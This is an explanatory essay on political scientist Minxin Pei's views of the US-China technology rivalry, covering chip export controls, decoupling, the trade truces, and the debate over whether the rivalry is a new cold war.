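# Minxin Pei on US-China technology rivalry, export controls and decoupling

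## Who Minxin Pei is and what the technology dispute is about

Minxin Pei is a Chinese-American political scientist, born in Shanghai in 1957, who studies how the Chinese Communist Party holds on to power and how its methods harm the country. He teaches at Claremont McKenna College in California and edits the *China Leadership Monitor*, an online journal on elite Chinese politics. He has also written extensively about the technology rivalry between the United States and China. The US government restricts the sale of advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, to Chinese buyers, and the Chinese government is trying to produce at home what the country can no longer count on buying. Pei is a specialist in the party rather than in semiconductors, and his views on the chip dispute follow largely from his views on one-party rule.

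### Career and books

According to his CV, Claremont McKenna College's *Minxin Pei* (2023), Pei earned an English degree in Shanghai, taught English there for three years, and took a master's in creative writing at Pittsburgh before completing a doctorate in political science at Harvard in 1991. He taught at Princeton for most of the 1990s, spent a decade at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he directed the China programme, and moved to Claremont McKenna in July 2009. He took over the *China Leadership Monitor* on 1 September 2018. A few months earlier, according to ChinaFile's *China Leadership Monitor*, it was still a quarterly sponsored by the Hoover Institution at Stanford and edited by the Hoover fellow Alice Miller.

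Pei has published five books. The first (1994) compares how communism ended in China and the Soviet Union. The second, *China's Trapped Transition* (2006), makes the argument relevant here, that gradual market reform would ultimately fail because the party must keep significant control of the economy to survive. *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016) and *The Sentinel State* (2024) deal with corruption and surveillance. *The Broken China Dream* (2025) covers the period up to Xi Jinping, party leader since 2012. It argues that Deng Xiaoping, who launched the reforms after Mao's death, used capitalism to save the party and left the institutions of totalitarian rule intact, so Xi could later revive them.

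The common thesis is that one-party rule limits China's development. Past a certain point, the reforms that would keep the economy growing would also weaken the party's control, and the party puts keeping control ahead of growth.

Pei explains the mechanism most clearly in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2025). He thinks that once the first reforms work and growth makes the regime more secure, its leaders have less reason to attempt the next round, which is harder because it means privatising state-owned companies and giving up the key sectors of the economy. Deng had assumed that the party would keep reforming because rising living standards earned it support. As evidence, Pei cites the decade under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, in which he can hardly find one major economic reform. Productivity growth fell steadily in the second half of that decade, while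 exports, a young workforce and a credit bubble kept the headline figures high.

A party that will not give up control of the economy will also direct the drive for new technology. In *Threading the Needle*, Pei (2021) doubted the goals of China's 14th Five-Year Plan, the government's economic programme for 2021 to 2025, partly because of Beijing's poor record with industrial policy.

Pei has held the same thesis for twenty years, but the forecasts he draws from it have changed. Journal of Democracy's *Minxin Pei* summarises his October 2016 essay, *Transition in China? More Likely Than You Think*, in which he saw China entering a "transition zone" that would threaten its ability to combine authoritarian rule with high growth. Around the same time he held a MacArthur Foundation grant to study possible pathways to democracy in China. His CV lists a later grant for a project on how the reforms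 ended in "neo-Stalinism and a new cold war". Growth did slow after 2016, but authoritarian rule hardened, which Pei now says few observers foresaw before Xi's rise. The thesis is therefore more useful for identifying a constraint on the regime than for predicting how the regime will respond.

### Columns and long essays

Pei has published more than seven hundred opinion pieces since 1992, according to his CV. Project Syndicate's *Minxin Pei* lists 99 commentaries since 2006 for that service, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers around the world. The most recent is from January 2023. He has written for *Foreign Affairs* since 1998, including a long article in 2020 on Xi's weakness and another in 2022 on the paradox of Xi's power. He has also written for Nikkei's English-language Asian magazine, now *Nikkei Asia*.

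Sources disagree on when Pei was a Bloomberg Opinion columnist. His November 2023 CV lists him as a columnist "since 2021", but Claremont McKenna College's profile *Minxin Pei* gives 2023 to 2024. Both may be right if he contributed for two years before Bloomberg made him a regular columnist. His columns certainly continued into 2024, because Bloomberg was still running them that June.

How to read a claim by Pei depends on whether it comes from a column or an essay. His columns are short, have no notes and deliver a verdict. In April 2021, a month after China's legislature approved the new Five-Year Plan, he declared in The Japan Times that Beijing was already sabotaging it. In a Bloomberg column quoted by Claremont McKenna College, he warned that self-sufficiency at any cost "will only make China poorer and less secure". His essays in the *China Leadership Monitor* are different. *China's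 Emerging Grand Strategy*, published there on 30 August 2026, argues that Chinese leaders have come to see the rivalry as a long cold war. It has 36 notes, most of them to Chinese speeches, party documents and scholarship, and its tone is much more careful, with many phrases like "it is reasonable to assume". The essay is mostly about what Xi and his colleagues believe, and Pei saves most of his own judgement, which is less flattering to them, for the last few paragraphs. A sentence from the middle of such an essay is therefore often not his own opinion.

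### The terms

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American controls relevant to this dispute. Unlike tariffs, which make imports more expensive, these controls are meant to keep products such as American chips out of China at any price.

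Decoupling means deliberately cutting trade, investment and technology links between two economies, either in all sectors or in chosen ones. People switch between the two senses, and Pei uses both. Pei (2020), in *Beijing's New Economic Strategy*, explained the word as "comprehensive disengagement" and treated it as a central part of American strategy. By 2026 he was also describing selective decoupling, mainly in technology, as China's official policy.

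Chokepoint technologies are those for which China depends on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. The Chinese phrase refers to having one's neck choked. Liu He, then vice-premier and Xi's most trusted economic adviser, used it in a November 2020 newspaper article without defining it. Pei took him to mean critical Western components, such as American chips. Under its policy of technology self-sufficiency, China aims to protect itself from being cut off by making at home the critical technologies it now buys from abroad.

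Dual circulation is the wider growth strategy, which Xi outlined in April 2020. Pei describes two pillars: China's huge domestic market is to supply most of the demand, and the country is to use that market and its supply chains to maintain its links with the world economy. The Council on Foreign Relations stresses the first pillar, which shields China from outside shocks. The second is also meant to give China leverage. According to Pei, Xi said in the April speech that he wanted global supply chains to depend more on China, so that it could deter or punish anyone who deliberately cut off its supplies. China had a chance to use this leverage five years later.

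### Why chips are the point of pressure

Building a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes still more. The industry calls this processing capacity "compute". Most other ingredients of AI cross borders easily, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and anyone can copy software. Advanced chips are physical objects from a few companies, so they are about the easiest ingredient for a government to withhold.

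The machines matter too, because a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them, and its factories will need equipment that only a few firms, mostly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, can build to the highest standard. If Washington blocked only the chips, Chinese chipmakers would gain a captive market and could still buy the equipment to serve it.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, projects that in 2027 the United States would have twelve times the compute available to Chinese firms if the controls are strictly enforced, and six times without strict enforcement. By 2030, the ratio under strict enforcement would be either seventeen or five, depending entirely on how fast China expands its own chip production, which the controls on machines are meant to slow. These are scenarios, but they show why neither government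 treats chips as an ordinary product.

### The measures from 2018 to 2026

The first trade war began in 2018, when the United States and China imposed tariffs on each other's goods. It soon spread beyond tariffs. By late 2020 Pei was writing about American sanctions on trade, technology and finance, and the Atlantic Council observed that the Trump administration was restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors and the technology for making them.

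In October 2022, under President Biden, BIS put controls on advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment for China. It has since widened them "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The firm describes the purpose as limiting the compute that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier AI, military or civilian. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Washington has since licensed some exports to China of the H200, a powerful chip from the American designer Nvidia, though not its best.

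The second trade war began in 2025. Both sides raised tariffs again, but this time China had a chokepoint of its own. It restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and Pei credits this with undercutting American leverage. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce that autumn in Busan, South Korea. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027 (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*).

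The truce suspends measures without abolishing them. On the Chinese side, Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* reports that an extra 24 percent tariff on American goods stays on hold while another 10 percent tariff remains in force. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the pause on rare earth curbs also continues. On the American side, *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, lists two suspended measures, one against China's maritime industry and one that would have extended export controls from blacklisted firms to their affiliates. The basic chip controls stayed in place throughout.

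On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. They would apply to all exports, not only those to the United States. The draft has two levels of control, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). China would ban the export of core technology from large AI models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It could restrict the export of models with two trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), or with certain world-leading abilities. At least two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, already exceed that size. The draft also covers some chip designs, along with solar and biomedical technologies.

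A month later the United States closed a gap in its export controls. The controls had applied to the physical movement of chips, so a customer in Beijing could still remotely use chips in a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, days after the truce was extended and shortly before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though BIS issued it.

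The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explain, a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm is included. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, because linked data centres count as one.

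The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington fears that dealers pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Data centres that were already selling compute to Chinese companies on this scale have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

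## Why Pei describes the rivalry as a new cold war

By a new cold war, Pei means roughly a contest in which each government treats the other as its main adversary and regards its own dependence on the other as a danger, rather than a standoff between two armed camps. He thinks this contest will probably last for decades and that the tariffs and chip rules of the past eight years are part of it. In his fullest account, the August 2026 essay on China's grand strategy, he asks when Xi Jinping concluded that relations with the United States had become fundamentally hostile, and what Xi then decided to do.

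### Dating the change in Xi's thinking

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi thinks in private, so Pei works from his published speeches. He tracks when a phrase first appears and how often Xi repeats it. If Xi starts describing the outside world in a new way after an event, Pei takes it as a clue that the event changed Xi's mind. Xi had spoken of "chokepoint technologies" once, in 2013, but he returned to the phrase in 2018, the year the trade war began, and has used it regularly since. He first mentioned US-China "decoupling" in June 2019. "New cold war" followed in a January 2021 speech to the World Economic Forum, and Pei counts another 22 occasions between April 2021 and April 2026.

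Pei acknowledges that Chinese leaders have long warned of foreign hostility, but argues that their earlier warnings did not change policy. Deng said in 1989 that plenty of people abroad wished China harm, and in 2014 Xi told a conference on law enforcement that the West was stepping up its efforts to "westernize and divide us". Yet in October 2015 the party's outline for the 13th Five-Year Plan still described a fairly benign world and put economic development first, while the outline for the 14th, five years later, put security first.

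Xi's reports to the 2017 and 2022 party congresses allow a more direct comparison, because the speaker and the occasion are the same. In October 2017 Xi said that peace and development were still the theme of the era and that China's prospects were extremely bright. In October 2022 he spoke of blackmail, containment, blockades and "maximum pressure" from abroad, and gave the party new tasks, such as opposing decoupling and the formation of blocs against a single country. Pei attributes the change to the trade war, the near-total breakdown of relations in 2020 and President Biden's policy of competition.

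Word counts can show that official language changed, and roughly when, but they are weaker evidence of what leaders believe. According to Pei, Xi often presented a new cold war as a choice facing the major powers, but a leader who wanted to warn others against starting one would talk the same way. Twenty-two occasions in five years is only about four a year, and Pei does not say how many speeches he searched. Silence is just as hard to interpret. The China specialist Robert Daly wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2022 that Beijing avoided Cold War language in public while urgently preparing for a cold war.

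Pei's own chronology also fits a gradual hardening about as well as it fits a turning point in 2018, because its dates are spread over four years. He thinks Xi already saw the new cold war as a reality by April 2020, nine months before Xi used the words, but he contradicts himself later in the essay by writing that the phrase has been frequent in Xi's speeches since 2018. Another stock phrase, about "external suppression and containment", appeared only in October 2022.

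The planning documents and China's conduct are better evidence than the vocabulary. Officials have to act on the documents, and China apparently had no plan for the first trade war but was ready for the second.

### Mao's three phases

If Xi decided around 2020 that he faced a long struggle with a stronger opponent, he could draw on *On Protracted War*, the lectures Mao gave in May and June 1938, during the war with Japan. In Pei's summary, Mao argued that the weaker side should prolong the war because only time can change the balance of power. It can mobilise its own people and resources, hope that other countries combine against the enemy, and let the enemy tire. Mao relied most on mobilisation at home, which he controlled.

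Such a war has three phases. In the first, strategic defence, the stronger side has the initiative. In the second, stalemate, neither side has it, and Mao warned that this phase could be long and painful. In the third, the formerly weaker side goes on the offensive. Until then, it should fight only when it is certain to win and never stake the country on one decisive battle.

Pei finds this pattern in Chinese policy since 2020. He counts dual circulation and technology self-sufficiency as strategic defence, and Xi's "no-limit" friendship with Vladimir Putin, announced in February 2022, as a bid to tilt the balance of power. At home, Xi has made overtures to the private firms that his earlier policies damaged, and has told the public that America is determined to keep China from becoming strong. Pei adds that, apart from a few nearby disputes over Taiwan and with the Philippines and Japan,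 Xi has started nothing as risky as the Belt and Road Initiative, his programme of infrastructure lending abroad, or the artificial islands in the South China Sea.

All this fits Mao's doctrine, but it does not prove that Xi is following it. People in China use "protracted war" for any long, hard job, and Xi often uses it for his campaign against corruption. Pei has one closer link, a January 2021 remark by Chen Yixin, a protégé of Xi in the security apparatus, who described American containment as a protracted war. Still, almost any government facing a stronger rival would reduce its vulnerabilities, look for partners and play for time, and Pei concedes that a military theorist might find the advice mundane. The doctrine matters more for what it implies about the future, because a leader who believes in its three phases will regard China's present caution as temporary.

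Pei suggests that Xi may now believe China has reached the stalemate phase. The trade truce is holding, and wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have distracted the United States from East Asia. Trump's trade policy has led most American allies to hedge, and China's curbs on rare earths and its progress in technology must have raised Xi's confidence. Pei himself says it may be too early to declare a stalemate and that the phases can reverse. He also expects China's stagnant economy to make it harder to regain the initiative.

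Events since the essay appeared support that caution. China's draft controls on its own AI suggest that it now has technology worth withholding, but Washington's November rule showed that the United States still had the initiative in chips.

### Lessons from the Soviet collapse

Xi believes that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War at home. In a January 2018 speech that Pei quotes, Xi noted that the Soviet party had 200,000 members when it seized power, 2 million when it defeated Hitler and 20 million when it fell. He said that nobody resisted at the end because they had lost their ideals and beliefs. Pei concludes that Xi will treat censorship and social control as a core part of his strategy against the United States.

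Pei thinks Xi has the wrong explanation. He sees more agreement on three other Soviet mistakes: the leadership resisted serious economic reform, cut the country off from the world economy and contested American power all over the world. Xi seems to be avoiding the last two. For example, China has kept out of the conflicts in Venezuela and Iran, though both are its partners and its inaction has somewhat hurt its reputation. Pei is much more critical of Xi on reform. He argues that an obsession with ideological purity can produce excessive repression, endless purges and discrimination against private business, and he doubts that Xi can revive faith in communism in such a secular society.

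Pei's praise for China's restraint abroad reverses his earlier judgment. In *China is losing the new Cold War*, published in The Jordan Times in September 2018, he accused Beijing of repeating the Soviet mistake. He cited the trillion-dollar Belt and Road programme and $98.2 billion in grants and subsidised loans to six countries, including Venezuela, between 2000 and 2014. He wrote that the cold war had barely started and China was "already on track to lose". Beijing's behaviour has changed since then, but he had also predicted the outcome very early.

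Pei made a similar criticism of Washington in a June 2024 Bloomberg column, *The US Is Learning the Wrong Cold War Lessons on China*. In its opening line, quoted by Claremont McKenna College, he warns that "hoping for a repeat of history" is not the wisest way to win. Matt Pottinger, a former adviser to Trump, and the former congressman Mike Gallagher were among those in Washington who did hope for one. That spring they had called in *Foreign Affairs* for a policy of containment that would end in victory. In *The dangerous new call for regime change in Beijing*, the journalist Fareed Zakaria reports that Pottinger acknowledged on television that an effective strategy might lead to "some form of regime collapse". ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* includes a reply to the two men that it is unwise to bet on the collapse of a great power, especially the first American competitor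 in a century to pass 60 percent of US GDP.

### A bigger economy than the Soviet one

Pei (2021) had made the same kind of comparison three years earlier in *China is its own worst enemy*, an April 2021 Nikkei column. He put China's economy at close to 75 percent of America's in dollars, while the Soviet economy had never passed 50 percent. He argued that the United States would find full economic containment extremely hard because China was also the world's largest supplier of manufactured goods and its second-largest importer. An arms race had helped to bankrupt Moscow, but he expected the same approach to take much longer with China, if it worked at all. He added that China was still growing faster than the United States and would probably overtake it in dollar terms within a decade.

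Pei worried that such advantages would make Chinese leaders overconfident, and he thought this was already happening. China had massed fishing boats around a reef claimed by the Philippines, and it had answered modest European sanctions with countersanctions that put its investment treaty with the EU at risk. Leaders who felt this strong might also see no need for hard reforms at home.

The forecast that China's economy would match America's in ten years will almost certainly prove wrong. China's dollar GDP had to grow about three percentage points a year faster than America's, but the gap widened instead. By 2024 China's economy was a little under two thirds the size of America's, close to the 63 percent that *It Is Not Too Late to Prevent a Sino-American Cold War* (Pei, 2018) gave for 2017. To catch up by 2031 from that level, China's dollar GDP would have to grow about six points faster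 than America's every year.

Pei had begun to retreat within months. In *China Can't Win an Arms Race With the US*, written after Washington agreed in September 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, he put the ratio at about 70 percent and the time to overtake at 15 years. He thought China might eventually match the military spending of the United States alone, but had no chance of matching that of the Quad, which adds Japan, India and Australia, because the four countries' combined economies were twice the size of China's. If all four spent 3 percent of GDP on defence, they would spend $900 billion a year, compared with the $250 billion China spent in 2020.

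The Nikkei column's main point still holds, although the forecast failed. Dollar comparisons depend on exchange rates and inflation as well as growth, and even at its 2024 level China was well above the Soviet peak. If the United States tried to exhaust China, it would still face a much richer opponent than the Soviet Union.

### How Pei's framing changed

In July 2018 Pei saw a cold war as only one of three possible outcomes. He said in The Washington Diplomat's *U.S.-China Rivalry Could Shape New Sino-American Cold War* that in a cold war, containing China would become the organising principle of American foreign policy, and both sides would come to see economic interdependence as an unacceptable liability. An arms race would follow, perhaps with proxy wars. He thought "managed strategic conflict" was more likely, with military competition but no proxy wars, and gradual, incomplete economic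 disengagement. In the short term he expected only a series of separate disputes, each settled by its own bargain, because Trump had no strategy.

He wavered through that autumn. In September he wrote as if the cold war had begun, but in October Pei (2018) wrote that it was not too late to change course, and warned of a world split into two trade blocs, with incompatible technical standards and deadlocked climate talks. In November he advised Beijing to end the trade war with large concessions and to stop militarising the South China Sea.

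By March 2019 Pei had adopted the term "new cold war". In *The High Costs of the New Cold War with China*, he called it "convenient" but said the contest would differ radically from the original Cold War. The decisive battles would be over trade, technology and investment. He expected America to win eventually, but only if it compensated its allies for what they would lose by cutting ties with China, whereas Trump was putting tariffs on those allies.

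Pei then began to use the phrase regularly. In a Taipei Times article quoted by Claremont McKenna College, he wrote that East Asia had replaced Europe as the main theatre of "the unfolding new 'cold war'". His CV at the college lists his book *The Broken China Dream*, then under contract, with a subtitle ending "Neo-Stalinist Rule and a New Cold War", but the book was published with the subtitle *How Reform Revived Totalitarianism*.

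Pei still calls the rivalry a cold war, but he now uses the term more loosely than he defined it in 2018. By his 2018 definitions, the rivalry in 2026 looks more like managed strategic conflict, which is a milder term. Economic disengagement is partial and mostly confined to technology, and the two presidents still meet and extend truces. There is also no proxy war, unless one counts China's support for Russia in Ukraine.

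### The case against the analogy

Thomas Christensen, a Columbia professor who helped run the State Department's East Asia policy from 2006 to 2008, thinks "new cold war" is the wrong name. In *No New Cold War*, Christensen (2020) argues that the US-Soviet contest was so dangerous because of three things that are missing today: a global struggle over ideology, separate economic blocs and opposing alliance systems. If all three were present together now, the rivalry would spread to land borders around the world, as it did in Korea and Vietnam, and each side would arm proxies there.

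On ideology, Christensen examines the passage most often cited against China, Xi's 2017 statement to the party congress that Chinese socialism offered a new option for developing countries. Weeks later, Xi told a meeting of foreign political parties that China does not export its model or ask others to copy it. Because that meeting was the obvious place to make converts, Christensen thinks the earlier statement was meant to justify party rule at home. He says he would change his mind if China tried to undermine democracy itself in countries outside the territory it claims.

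Christensen also argues that a cold war is an outcome involving many countries, and that no single government can create one by declaring it. If he is right, Xi's speeches could not settle whether a new cold war has begun, however exactly Pei dated them. Michael Auslin of the Hoover Institution sets a different test in *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?*, the roundtable introduced by Rehman. He says both sides must acknowledge that they are in a cold war, and in 2018 he thought neither did. Pei's evidence is the right kind for this test because it concerns whether Beijing has changed its mind.

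Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Moscow, is closer to the middle. In *Cold War Lessons and Fallacies for US-China Relations Today*, published a few months before Pei's Nikkei column, McFaul (2020) accepts that two powers again stand well ahead of the rest and that their political systems threaten each other. He still thinks the analogy misleads more than it clarifies. Soviet leaders did not have to consider lost trade when they invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, but Chinese leaders would have to before attacking Taiwan. China had a formal military alliance only with North Korea, and its efforts to spread its ideas had not produced a single new Leninist regime. McFaul also urges humility about forecasts of China's rise, because American analysts once made similar forecasts about the Soviet economy.

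McFaul keeps to this position in his book *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (2025). In an article for the Hoover Institution, he adds that middle powers such as India, Brazil and Indonesia do not take sides as most countries once did. Like Pei, he expects the rivalry to last for decades.

Pei grants most of this. In his 2019 column, he contrasts the rival military alliances of the old Cold War with the US and Chinese economies, which are closely tied to each other and to the world, and argues that neither ideology nor weaponry will decide the new one. In the Nikkei column, he wrote that many countries would be reluctant to take sides. He is less consistent about alliances. Later that year, he described the Quad as fast becoming a military alliance against China, whereas Christensen had found that the Quad's strategic depth was limited and that India in particular was unwilling to join a zero-sum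 contest over ideology.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what "cold war" means. In *The New Cold War*, Brands and Gaddis distinguish a cold war, which is any protracted international rivalry, from the Cold War, a particular struggle that ended by 1991. Pei uses the term in the general sense, while Christensen mainly denies that the Cold War is returning.

Pei, Christensen and McFaul differ more over what to do. Christensen fears that Cold War policies and rhetoric would drive away the allies America needs. Pei also thinks America needs allies, but in 2019 he called isolating China economically "crucial to gaining the upper hand". McFaul sees economic ties between the two countries mainly as a restraint on both governments. Pei accepted in 2018 that the governments would have far less reason for restraint without those ties, yet he expects the decisive battles to be fought over them.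 The 2025 trade war gave some support to both Pei and McFaul, because each government used the other's dependence as a weapon and then they agreed to a truce. In a PBS interview that November, McFaul said of the trade war that the Chinese "have choke points over us too", and that the United States had backed down in a game of chicken (Nawaz, Kotuby and Gold, *In new book, Michael McFaul explores the global fight*).

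## What Pei says export controls and decoupling cost each side

Pei thinks that both governments now put security above the economy and that China will lose more by it. In a Bloomberg column summarised by Claremont McKenna College, he argued that economic damage would thwart China's effort to catch up with the United States. "One of them has to be wrong," he wrote, "and it is probably China." In another opinion piece, according to the college, he argued that putting security first would hurt both countries, because trade and finance tie them together. The title of a 2024 Bloomberg column, *To Beat China, US Should Stop Acting Like China*, is also a warning to Washington.

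In *No Easy Road for U.S. in Decoupling* (2019), Pei called the strategic case for decoupling compelling for both governments. American hawks wanted to slow China's growth and so limit its power, while their Chinese counterparts wanted to end a risky dependence. He expected the United States to suffer heavy losses too, but relatively smaller ones, because its economy depends less on the rest of the world than Europe's or Japan's and could adjust.

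### From lost markets to a weaker state

Pei set out the costs to China most fully in *As the world questions globalization, China will become the big loser*, which the *Los Angeles Times* published in April 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. He expected the war to speed up the division of the world into a democratic and an autocratic bloc.

Pei began with China's exports to the United States, the EU and Japan, which came to nearly $1.3 trillion of goods in 2021, 38 percent of everything it exported. He thought China's access to those markets would probably halve within a decade, leaving about $600 billion of goods a year in need of other buyers. He doubted that Chinese consumers could buy that much more, given the country's debts, ageing population, collapsing property sector and thin social protection. Factory closures would put people out of work and reduce demand further.

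China would also lose access to technology. Pei wrote that American sanctions had already crippled the telecoms company Huawei and kept the chipmaker SMIC from getting the most advanced technology. He thought China would have "little chance of winning the technology race" if Washington persuaded the EU and Japan to revive CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies limited sales to the Soviet bloc.

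Pei found the loss of competition the hardest harm to measure, and possibly the greatest. Chinese products had improved a great deal in twenty years, largely because Chinese companies had to compete with Western ones. Companies sheltered from those rivals would have less reason to raise quality or cut costs, so they would innovate less.

Pei accepted that all this might be bearable if it made China safer. He thought it might at first, by reducing China's exposure to the financial sanctions the West had just used against Russia. But he argued that China's influence abroad and the party's standing at home would decline with the economy, so a policy meant to improve security would eventually weaken it. He cited the precedent of Mao, whose self-reliance and militancy had left China poor and isolated.

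Pei's forecast about exports has held up least well so far. In *More Method than Madness*, his essay on the second trade war, Pei (2025) reports that China's direct sales to the United States fell by nearly 21 percent in the second quarter of 2025. But in his 2026 essay on grand strategy, he mentions that China's exports grew and that goods bound for America were diverted through third countries. His forecast covers a decade, however, and the diverted goods still depend on American buyers, so Washington could still close that route. Exporters may also be accepting lower profits to keep up their volumes. In October 2025 the economist Robin Brooks, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that American tariffs were causing steep drops in Chinese exporters' profits.

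The argument about competition holds only if foreign rivals are the ones that matter. Chinese carmakers and AI companies also compete fiercely with one another, and Pei calls China's achievements in AI, electric vehicles and clean energy "eye-catching". He contrasts them with a stagnant wider economy, which fits his thesis, but that stagnation is hard to blame on decoupling when he also blames debt and the property slump.

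### Pei on the chip controls

Pei made his remarks about Huawei and SMIC six months before the October 2022 controls. He does not assess those controls or any later chip rule in his 2025 and 2026 essays. In the 2026 essay, he calls export controls "offensive tools" that Beijing wants to blunt, but he does not say whether they have worked.

In 2019 Pei argued that decoupling by the United States alone would hurt China but not cripple it. The EU and Japan together had bought $509 billion of Chinese goods in 2018, almost as much as the $540 billion that the United States bought, and European companies had invested far more in China than American ones. He doubted that these allies would follow the United States, because they felt less threatened by China, wanted its help on climate change and would lose proportionally more if they lost its market. He thought only a series of Chinese blunders,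 such as a crackdown in Hong Kong or an attack on Taiwan, might change their minds. China did crack down on Hong Kong in 2020, but Europe continued to trade with it.

Chip-making equipment is the main exception, because Washington needed cooperation from only a few allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, and secured it. If Pei's reasoning is right, controls on equipment should have hurt China more than the broader attempt at decoupling.

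### Whether the controls hold China back

Rasser and Wolf (2022) supported the controls early, arguing in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the Biden administration had got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws. Supporters now complain mostly about enforcement. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China. The day their article appeared, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

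The main argument for selling the chips is that Chinese companies will stay dependent on them and have less reason to develop their own. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that some policymakers now felt misled by that argument, because Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology (EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*).

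James Lewis, who helped negotiate the international agreement that replaced CoCom, argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* that restrictions on chipmaking equipment have set China back years, but restrictions on chips have only sped up Chinese efforts to replace them. He would sell China the chips and withhold the machines. He gives examples of American companies losing out to foreign ones. When Washington blocked satellite exports, for instance, European manufacturers developed their own component suppliers and American companies permanently lost market share.

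Lewis also thought that worries about China using advanced chips for AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, a view that now looks wrong. In November 2026 *The Business Times* reported, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to American chips in overseas data centres. The report relies on unnamed sources, and access may not be lost completely. The November rule allows licences, and Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that it gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Still, the expected delay implies that Moonshot does not think it could easily replace those chips.

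The economist Lee Branstetter thinks the controls are insufficient, though he does not oppose them. In *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024), he points out that Huawei, which Pei had called crippled, replaced American components faster than expected and was again selling advanced phones in China. He expects broader controls to cost more and achieve less, because allies and companies that give up more revenue have more reason to let goods through. He would rather build on American strengths by admitting far more foreign engineers, with up to 500,000 skilled-worker visas a year. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership.

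CoCom (1949 to 1994) is the longest test of such controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2025, finds that it plausibly helped the West keep its military lead, but that much restricted technology still got through. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet theft and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so neither deserves much weight. The study explains more confidently why the Soviet Union stayed behind. The Soviets obtained a great deal of Western technology but could not make good use of it, because factory managers had to meet quotas and risked missing them if they installed unfamiliar technology.

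Soviet factories were thus an extreme case of the sheltered firms Pei warns about. According to the study, China is a harder target because its companies have faced international competition and are good at absorbing foreign technology. If Pei is right, however, decoupling will slowly remove the competition that made them good at it. The study's view may therefore hold in the short term and Pei's in the long term.

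Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 illustrate how much substitution could narrow the American lead in compute. Under strict enforcement, which includes withdrawing the H200 licences, the lead is seventeenfold if China's own chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly. Under a permissive policy, in which Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers, the lead is only fivefold with slow growth and threefold with fast growth.

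Strict controls therefore produce a bigger lead in either case, as long as they do not affect how fast Chinese production grows. Critics of the chip controls say they do. If strict controls led to fast growth and permissive ones to slow growth, the ratio would be five under both policies, and the United States would have given up the revenue for nothing. Much depends on whether Beijing would slow its push for self-reliance if it could buy more American chips. Rhodium expects American policy to stay muddled and Beijing to continue that push, which suggests it would not.

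### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China also restricted exports of seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It accounts for about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth processing, according to *The Fault Lines in China's Power* (2026). Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys, so Beijing matched the tariffs and added the mineral controls to make up the difference.

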